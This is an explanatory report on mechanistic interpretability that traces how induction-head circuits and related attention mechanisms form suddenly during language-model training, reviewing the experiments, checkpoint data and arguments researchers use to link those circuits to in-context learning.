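# Sudden circuit formation in language models as a target for mechanistic interpretability

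## Background: how language models train and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. Most of this work studies finished models. A smaller line of research follows models through training, and has found that some internal mechanisms appear within a short part of a long training run. The standard example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form early in training, at the same time as a sharp improvement in the model's use of context.

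### Prediction, loss and training

A language model receives text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The first models in the openly published OLMo family had a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *OLMo*).

*Loss* is the average penalty over all tokens, where the penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The penalty is 2.3 nats for a probability of 0.1, 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token, which is roughly where training starts. Because loss is an average, a large improvement on a few tokens barely changes it. If the probability of one token in a hundred rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the rest stay the same, the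 loss falls by only 0.016 nats.

Before training, the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its computation) have random values. In each training *step*, the model makes predictions for a *batch* of text, the training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on that batch, and an optimiser moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Batch size varies between projects, so the same step number can correspond to different amounts of text in different models. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia, another public family, and about 4 billion in the first OLMo models. The size of the parameter changes also varies within a run. Groeneveld and colleagues raised it gradually over OLMo's first 5,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, so the early steps of such a run differ from later ones in this respect too.

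A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one step of training. Anyone with the file can run or measure the model as it was at that step, or resume training from there.

The starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text are random. A *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines both. Researchers usually compare runs with different seeds to find out whether an event results from the training recipe or is an accident of one run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) notes that Pythia models come in nine such runs. Even the same starting point does not guarantee the same run. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops OLMo, retrained the opening stretch of one model from its original initial parameters and got slightly different checkpoints. Ai2's model card for the rerun, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, explains that large training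 systems are not fully deterministic.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer maintains a vector, 2,048 numbers long in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which researchers call the *residual stream*. The vector starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Then the model's layers (16 of them in Pythia 1B) each add something to it:

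$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that output is added. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling operation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this additive form is important to interpretability because the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components have written into it. Researchers can therefore isolate what one component contributed. Components in different layers also interact through the stream, since a later component takes as its input whatever earlier ones wrote.

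*Attention heads* are the parts that move information between positions. Pythia 1B has 128 of them, eight in each layer. Each head has two functions, with separate parameters for each.

The query-key part determines where the head looks. One matrix, $W_Q$, turns the stream at the current position $t$ into a query, and another, $W_K$, turns the stream at each position $t'$ up to and including the current one into a key. The match between query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

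$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_{t'})}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax exaggerates differences. With three positions to choose from, scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head takes almost everything from the first.

The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Two more matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, transform the stream at each source position, and the head adds the weighted sum $\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'} W_O W_V h_{t'}$ to the stream at position $t$. A head might attend to the right position and still write nothing that helps the prediction. A map of attention weights, the most common way to visualize a head, shows only the query-key part.

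### Circuits, ablation and in-context learning

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable function. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components such as heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. In a transformer, an edge usually means that one component writes to the residual stream and a later component uses what it wrote. Circuits can be very small; the one behind induction heads needs only two attention heads, in different layers.

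Components can be active during a task that does not depend on them. Researchers usually test for dependence by *ablation*, in which they remove or replace a component's output and measure what the model loses. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) sets the contributions of a group of heads to zero, then does the same to an equal number of other heads in the same layers. This comparison is needed because removing *any* few heads from those layers might impair the model. On a larger scale, Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers.

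Ablating parts of a finished model does not establish how the model acquired an ability during training. Suppose a model can no longer continue repeated patterns after a researcher removes its induction heads. As Barez and colleagues point out, this shows that the behaviour depends on those heads at that checkpoint. It is a stronger claim that the model gained the ability because the heads formed, and testing that claim requires intervening in the training run itself.

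*In-context learning* is a model's use of earlier material in a text to improve its predictions, without any change to its parameters. Researchers use the term in two ways. Many people mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task (such as three English words with their French translations) and the model completes the next one. Olsson and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the fall in loss as the model gets further into a text and has more context to draw on. They measure it with an *in-context learning score*, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more in-context learning. For example, a hypothetical model with a loss of 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500 has a score of −0.4, which means that the additional context multiplies the probability of the correct token by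 about 1.5 on (geometric) average.

Olsson and colleagues concede that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, though they report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. The more serious drawback, which they also acknowledge, is that the score combines every way context can help. A model might improve because it has picked up the topic, a character's name or a verbatim repetition, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

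### Change during training and change with model size

Discussions of "sudden" abilities in AI often confuse two kinds of change. The first happens during a single training run, when a model fails at a task at one checkpoint and does it well a little later. The second appears when researchers compare finished models of different sizes and find that the large ones can do a task, such as adding multi-digit numbers, that the small ones can't.

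Graphs over training steps and graphs over model size can both show a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, but they support different investigations. Each point along a training run is the same network at a later step. A researcher can list the components that changed during the steep rise, then restart training from a checkpoint just before it with one factor altered. Points on a graph of model size are separate networks, and no training steps connect them. Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other settings. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models designed to be as uniform as possible, but the learning rate (which scales each parameter change) is still about eight times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

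This report is mainly about changes within a single training run, but whether such a change occurs can depend on model size. Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were more frequent in the training text. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models throughout training.

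Many papers call such events "phase transitions" or "phase changes". The term comes from physics, where it describes changes like water freezing, in which some property of the material, or its rate of change, jumps at a definite temperature. The mathematics of phase transitions strictly applies to infinitely large systems, and few interpretability papers claim anything that exact about a neural network. Barez and colleagues, for instance, use "phase transition" broadly for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and internals shift together. In this report, a *transition* is a change in a model's mechanism or behaviour concentrated in a short part of training. "Short" is relative to the whole run and can still mean a thousand steps or more.

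### Public models with saved checkpoints

To study a transition, researchers need checkpoints from before, during and after it, but companies seldom publish these. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues surveyed six commonly used model families. The model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in the GPT-Neo family, eight in BLOOM, and one or two in each of the other four. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators, has 154 checkpoints for each model, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They include the untrained model, steps that double from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000, when the model has trained on about 300 billion tokens. All sizes saw the same data in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct the exact contents of each batch.

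OLMo models train for much longer than Pythia, on trillions of tokens, and Ai2 also publishes their data and hundreds of checkpoints. OLMoE is a related *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. These models train on an amount of text closer to current practice than Pythia does, but they have fewer public checkpoints from early in training.

How thin the checkpoint coverage is depends on the version. The figures below draw on Ai2's model cards and on papers that worked with the checkpoints: Xu's study, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) and *Output Dilution* (2026).

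| Model | Untrained model included? | First checkpoint after training begins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | yes | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B, July 2024 | no | step 1,000 (2 billion) | Xu |
| OLMo 2 1B, main run | yes | step 10,000 (21 billion) | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training rerun | yes | step 1,000 (2 billion) | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | no | about 1 billion tokens | *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* |
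| OLMo 3 7B | yes | step 1,000 or earlier | *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* |
| OLMoE | no | step 5,000 (20 billion) | *Output Dilution* |

Some of these figures conflict with others in circulation. For the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, the example in Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* labels step 1,000 as 4 billion tokens, twice Xu's number. Xu's must be right, since the run covered 3.05 trillion tokens in 1,454,000 steps, or 2.1 million per step. (The label may be a leftover from the first OLMo models, whose batches were twice as large.)

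*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that Ai2 saves a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B at least every thousand steps and publishes 267 of them. But Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* gives the length of the run as 4 trillion tokens, or about 1.9 million steps at roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, so the published checkpoints must be much sparser than the saved ones. Ai2's rerun fills the early gap with 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000, which is about 76 billion tokens according to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026). The rerun is not identical to the main run, so a transition may occur at a different step in each.

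A transition can fit between two checkpoints if they are too far apart. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One or two of Pythia's regular checkpoints would fall within a window of that width. The main OLMo 2 1B release would have at most one checkpoint there, and a steady rise across the window could look the same as an instantaneous jump.

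Researchers often analyze only some of the saved checkpoints to reduce computation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens. That number is reasonable for studying the order in which models acquire skills, as the paper does, but far too small to show the shape of a single fast transition.

Studies also cannot pinpoint when a circuit formed if it is already present in the first available checkpoint. Xu reports that OLMoE has an induction circuit at 20 billion tokens, but no earlier checkpoint is public, so the circuit may have formed at any time up to that point.

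## The induction circuit and its sudden appearance

An induction circuit continues a pattern that has already occurred once in a text. Take the sequence

A B C A B ?

where the letters can stand for any tokens. The last token, B, has occurred before, and C came after it, so C is a reasonable prediction. A table of which tokens usually follow B in the training data would give this answer only if C happened to be a common one. The circuit gives it for any A, B and C, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

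### How the two heads work together

The *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. When token C follows token B, the head adds "preceded by B" to the residual stream at C's position, which already records that the current token is C. It writes this in a different subspace (a separate set of directions in the vector), so later components can distinguish the previous token from the current one.

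The *induction head* is in a later layer. At the second B, its query represents the current token, B, and its keys represent the labels that the previous-token head wrote:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Label: "preceded by" | none | A | B | C | A |
| Matches the query "B"? | no | no | yes | no | no |

Only position 3 matches, so the induction head puts most of its attention there. Its output-value part copies the token there, C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. If the next token is C, the same process matches the label at position 4 and predicts A. The circuit can reproduce a long repeated passage this way, one token at a time.

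The same steps appear in the attention formula. Let $e_X$ be the starting vector for token X, and let $P$ be the previous-token head's output-value matrix, $W_O W_V$. After that head has acted, the stream at position 3 is $e_C + P e_B$. Ignoring the scaling factor and the label at position 5, the induction head's score from position 5 to position 3 is

$$(W_Q e_B)\cdot W_K(e_C + P e_B) = (W_Q e_B)\cdot(W_K e_C) + (W_Q e_B)\cdot(W_K P e_B)$$

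The first term on the right compares the current token with the token at position 3. The second compares the current token with the one *before* position 3. An induction head's parameters make the second term large when those two tokens match, and the head makes little use of the first term. Olsson and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's key matrix reads another head's output.

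An ordinary one-layer model has only the first term. Its heads all read the stream before any of them has written to it, so the stream at C contains nothing about B. If the text were A B D C A B, the right continuation would be D, but a one-layer head at the last B would give C the same score as in the original sequence, apart from any effect of distance. The head can learn that C often follows B in general, but it cannot detect whether C followed B in this text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) mention in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a single layer could theoretically do the task if the length of the model's vectors increased exponentially.

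Some models produce the same behaviour with a different circuit. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues found signs of a circuit that uses token positions. At the second B, an earlier head finds the first B and copies its position, 2. The induction head adds one and attends to position 3. This circuit also needs two layers.

In a test on a two-layer model, the simple description accounted for nearly everything the previous-token head does and most, but not all, of what the induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction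 head, attention only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

Circuits are hard to read from the parameters of large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. The tokens are random to exclude heads that merely attend to plausible next words.

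### A sharp change early in training

Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in small, fully trained models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Olsson and colleagues began the study of how the circuit forms by tracking it through training, and published their results in March 2022. They believed they were the first to explain an abrupt change in machine learning in terms of its underlying mechanism.

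Olsson and colleagues draw their main evidence from twelve small models and six "full-scale" ones. The small models have one to six layers, and half of them have no MLPs, which makes them easier to analyse. Each trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters but have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, with the step count doubling from one to the next. The other 16 of the 34 models are variants for particular experiments. The researchers trained each model once, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed.

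In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score (loss at token 500 minus loss at token 50) dropped abruptly from between 0 and −0.15 nats to about −0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads appeared over the same period, as a group of heads suddenly began to attend to the right token on repeated random sequences. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, and their score never improved much.

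The change is also visible in the ordinary loss curve. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it fell faster for a while before slowing again. Olsson and colleagues call this a "bump", and it was the only one in training. A change has to affect many predictions to show up in the average loss.

To see which predictions had changed, Olsson and colleagues compared the models' losses on individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involved repetition. The phrase "The Dursleys", which takes four tokens, occurs several times in the passage, and the models became much better at predicting its last token. They became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". An induction head would make exactly this error, so this is more specific evidence than a general improvement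 would be. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an anecdote from one passage.

Later papers give different dates for the transition. Barez and colleagues put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues put it at 1 to 3 billion. Both cite Olsson and colleagues, whose main text gives the first range for the models in general and whose technical details at the end give the second for the small models. Checkpoint spacing may account for some of the difference. Most of the full-scale models have consecutive checkpoints at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, too far apart to locate the transition precisely. The range for the small models is based on much denser data.

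In the small models, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier window of 1 to 3 billion. This complicates Olsson and colleagues' claim that the transition does not correspond to any scheduled change in the training settings. Neither window applies to all transformers. Aoyama and colleagues cite an earlier study, by two of them, in which induction heads formed anywhere between 64 million and 2 billion tokens.

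### Six arguments for a larger claim

Olsson and colleagues wanted to establish more than the existence of a transition. Their hypothesis is that induction heads carry out *most* in-context learning, in transformers of any size. They offer six arguments and rate the strength of each for three groups of models:

| Argument that induction heads do most in-context learning | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
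|---|---|---|---|
| They form when in-context learning improves | medium | medium | medium |
| Changing when they can form moves the improvement | medium | medium | weak |
| Removing them reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | not tested |
| The same heads also do abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility |
| Their mechanism explains the improvement | weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy |
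| *Overall rating* | *strong* | *medium* | *medium* |

The ratings are higher for the more modest claim that induction heads contribute at least something. The overall evidence for it is rated strong in both groups of small models and medium in large ones.

The match in timing is the only argument rated "medium" for large models, and it is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that a coincidence is less surprising when a model has only 15 checkpoints. Another mechanism could also have formed at the same time. Perhaps the transition is when a model begins to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are one of several results. A constant score after the transition doesn't rule out other mechanisms either. The model's loss at token 50 keeps falling, so keeping the same gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 may require new mechanisms later in training.

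Ablation gives the strongest evidence for small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score came from the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. The researchers explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context, so when a model loses some of its general knowledge, context improves its predictions more.

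With MLPs present, ablations are harder to interpret, because part of the effect of context may come from heads and MLPs acting together. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on the score, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why. They did not run full ablations on the large models because of the computation required, which they estimated grows as the 1.33 power of model size. A model ten times larger would need about 21 times as much.

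For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues relied on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that meet the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens but also seem to match tokens that are *similar* to the current one, where a simple induction head needs an identical token. One attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On average, it places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. A few heads and tasks can't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way, and Olsson and colleagues claim only that the examples make their hypothesis plausible.

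The argument from mechanism is nearly deductive. A component that finds earlier examples and copies what followed them should improve predictions as the text gets longer, because there are more examples to find. This supports the claim that induction heads contribute to the improvement in any model that has them, but it doesn't show how much. In two-layer models without MLPs, the researchers could go further by ruling out alternatives. The only other explanation they could identify was simpler copying heads, but one-layer models also have these and don't show the same improvement.

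The last argument is that small and large models look alike on every measure in the study. Their scores are similar before and after the transition, and all models with more than one layer form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues caution that the inference from small models to large ones could fail because larger models have more heads, and so more room for other circuits that combine layers. If those circuits also form during the transition, they could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

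### The smeared-key experiment

Most of these arguments rely on observation or on removing parts from a trained model. In one experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed whether and when the circuit could form.

An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token. In an ordinary transformer a previous-token head has to supply it. The researchers built a shortcut into the attention computation by mixing, or "smearing", each position's key with the key from the position before it:

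$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own trainable parameter $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a proportion between 0 and 1. When the proportion is 1, the head has ordinary keys, and when it is 0, every key comes entirely from the previous position.

In the earlier sequence A B C A B, a proportion near 0 makes the key at C nearly the same as the key for B, so a query for B at the end of the sequence matches at C. The modification doesn't change the values, so the head still copies C. A single head in a single layer can now do what the whole circuit does, but it doesn't have to, because training can leave $\alpha$ at a value that gives ordinary keys.

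The researchers then trained smeared-key models with one and two layers and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, the one-layer model should now go through the transition, and the two-layer model might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

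The results fitted the first prediction. The one-layer smeared-key model showed a sharp improvement in in-context learning, which the ordinary one-layer model never showed. The transition came earlier in the two-layer smeared-key model than in the ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues write that this holds for "two-layer and larger models", and Barez and colleagues repeat it for "deeper models", but the experiment included no smeared-key model with more than two layers. There was also only one run per model, so the shift in timing is weaker evidence than the one-layer result, where the effect is either present or absent.

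Barez and colleagues argue that the smeared-key experiment supports a conclusion about how the ability arose, which ablation cannot do. Ablation can show that a finished model depends on its induction heads, but the ability might have arisen in some other way and come to depend on them later. The experiment changes the conditions for forming the mechanism before the ability exists, and the ability changes with them.

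The smeared-key experiment also weakens the rival explanation that the improvement depends on a general capacity to combine layers, because the improvement appears in a one-layer model, which has no second layer to combine with the first. However, the experiment isolates something slightly broader than the induction head. Smeared keys give a head access to the preceding token for any purpose, and the head might learn more than one use for it. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning. They add that larger models may have other mechanisms, and that the main mechanism could change later in training.

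### Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

After the transition, the in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models do predict better, but Olsson and colleagues found that they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Both kinds of model then improve by a similar amount over the rest. The score therefore captures little of the difference between large and tiny models in learning a task from examples.

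Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot learning directly. They compared induction heads with *function vector* (FV) heads, another kind of head that earlier research had linked to few-shot learning. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot → cold" and "tall → short", the output of the FV heads represents the task, in this case giving the opposite. If researchers add that output to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to perform the task.

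To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's FV score is the resulting gain for the correct answer:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

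Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A high score means this head alone can restore some of the information the shuffling destroyed.

They applied this to 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In each model they compared the top 2% of heads by FV score with the top 2% by induction score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two properties are correlated, and in most models FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

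This correlation can make an ablation study misleading, because removing the top 10% of heads by induction score is likely to remove many FV heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice, once without restriction and once leaving the top 2% of heads of the other kind intact. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

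Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. Protecting the FV heads from removal eliminated most of this effect. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads was then about as harmful as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while protecting induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing either kind of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

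Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, as Olsson and colleagues had. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both the general benefit of a longer text, for which induction heads matter more, and learning a task from examples, for which FV heads matter more.

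Results for small models still disagree when the measure is the same. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the loss difference no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models. Differences between the experiments might explain this. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero, and their clearest results came from models without MLPs. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads from models with MLPs and left in place any that were also strong FV heads.

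Yin and Steinhardt also examined how the two kinds of head develop during training, using eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens). FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many FV heads had started as induction heads. Their induction scores rose with those of the other induction heads, then declined as their FV scores increased. No head changed from an FV head into an induction head.

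Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. One is that a head first learns induction, the simpler mechanism, which training later replaces with one that works better for few-shot tasks. This fits the one-way development from induction heads to FV heads, but doesn't explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores. The other is that these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided between several functions. In that case, FV heads with no sign of induction should matter less, yet removing them still caused substantial damage. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation but call it a conjecture.

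Given the timing, induction heads may contribute to few-shot learning after all. In every Pythia model, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before FV heads were strong. Induction heads may have produced that early gain, and they may also have been necessary for the later FV heads to form. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test either possibility. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. Like the smeared-key experiment, this would intervene on circuit formation.

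## Why researchers study sudden changes

Induction heads are a small part of a language model and form during a small part of its training. Researchers have given five main reasons for studying sudden changes like this. Three concern method, because a sudden change can make it easier to find out what a component does. The fourth is that studying these changes might give researchers a manageable list of what there is to explain in a model. The fifth is safety, because an ability that develops suddenly may appear after developers have finished testing for it.

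### Comparing the model before and after

When an ability develops slowly, researchers have to compare checkpoints that are far apart to see any difference, and those checkpoints will differ in many other ways. A sudden change lets them compare checkpoints that are closer together. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads form during perhaps 1–2% of training, yet over 75% of the final in-context learning score develops in the same window. The components that changed in that window are the obvious candidates for the mechanism behind in-context learning. Close checkpoints are also easier to compare because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may represent the same information differently at different stages of training, which would make a tool fitted to one checkpoint work less well on another.

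This argument assumes that little else changes during the transition, which is doubtful so early in training. The transition is short compared with the whole run, but the model sees about as much text during it as in all of its earlier training, and it would have improved in many ways without any induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had a partial control in their one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separate from the one-layer curve at the transition, and this gap is a better guide to the circuit's effect than the total change in loss.

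Researchers also checked whether the models were learning something different or just learning faster. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, then plotted the checkpoints in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of points varies. Every model's path except the one-layer model's turned abruptly during the transition, whereas a model that was only learning faster would have continued in the same direction.

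The comparison also works best if the components change as abruptly as the behaviour, but they may not. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually develop induction-like behaviour and together produce a sharp change in performance. A researcher who compared the model at the start and end of a short window might find that no single component had changed much.

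### Inferring a connection from shared timing

If a component and an ability appear abruptly and together in dozens of models, coincidence is unlikely. But timing is good evidence for a particular connection only if abrupt changes are rare. If five things change in the same window, they form ten possible pairs, and the timing supports a connection within each pair equally.

Several changes often happen at around the same time. Barez and colleagues cite work by Aoyama and Wilcox in which induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations specialise at the same time. At about that point, the models' predictions also correspond most closely to how long people take to read each word. Xu tracks induction heads alongside *attention sinks*, heads that attend to the first token regardless of the content. Researchers cannot tell from timing alone which of these changes, if any, depend on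 the induction heads.

The order in which components and abilities appear is informative because a component that forms after an ability cannot explain why the ability first appeared. For instance, function vector heads form too late in Pythia to explain the first gains in few-shot accuracy.

A component that a circuit needs should form before the circuit works. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on public checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, Pythia's strongest previous-token head already scored 0.37, about ten times the starting level, while the highest prefix-matching score (a head's attention to the token that induction would copy) was only 0.019. By the next checkpoint, the highest prefix-matching score was 0.93. The previous-token head also came first in OLMo and OLMo 2. The two-head mechanism predicts this order, although many unrelated things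 also happen before induction heads form.

### Blocking, hastening or delaying the change

A stronger test is to interfere with how the mechanism forms and see whether the ability changes too. The smeared-key experiment did this for induction heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason not to rely on ablation in a finished model. The component may be *vestigial*, meaning that it was useful early in training and then lost its function, but became so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

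Researchers can also interfere with a mechanism that develops gradually, so this argument does not require a sudden change. But a sudden change makes the result easier to interpret, because researchers can clearly see when a sharp rise has moved to a later step, while a delay in a slow rise can look like a weaker effect.

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. During training, some of its heads begin to attend between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In all three seeds, this syntactic attention appeared in a brief window. Soon afterwards, the models got much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Both changes happened as the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

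There was still reason to doubt the connection, because runs with more syntactic attention were not better at the task. The researchers therefore trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, and the sum is over pairs of grammatically related words. For each pair, $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head gives from one word to the other, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

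| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, which is good evidence that the model normally depends on it to learn grammar. They call it "necessary", but this is too strong for grammatical ability as a whole, because accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The intervention is also imprecise, since it discourages attention between related words for any purpose.

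Blocking one mechanism can also lead a model to learn another. When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a competing strategy that syntactic attention usually keeps it from learning. If so, the two models in the experiment learned different things, and the difference in their accuracy does not reflect only the contribution of the missing heads.

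Researchers can also block a mechanism by changing the training loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does this with models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers mask parts of the loss so that copying an earlier continuation no longer gives the right answer, which suppresses induction throughout training. They can then test whether more abstract in-context learning still develops.

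### Transitions as a list of things to explain

The arguments so far are about understanding one mechanism at a time. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious goal, which is to explain a whole model. If a network acquires its internal structure in a series of transitions, researchers could explain each transition in turn and build up an account of the finished model. The paper compares this with developmental biology, which explains an organism by tracing the steps of its growth from an embryo.

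Their working hypothesis is that networks learn enough through sudden transitions to make transitions "a valid organizing principle for interpretability", though they do not claim that networks learn everything this way. They also hope that transitions are easy to detect and that different networks go through similar ones, so that an explanation of one model would help explain the next.

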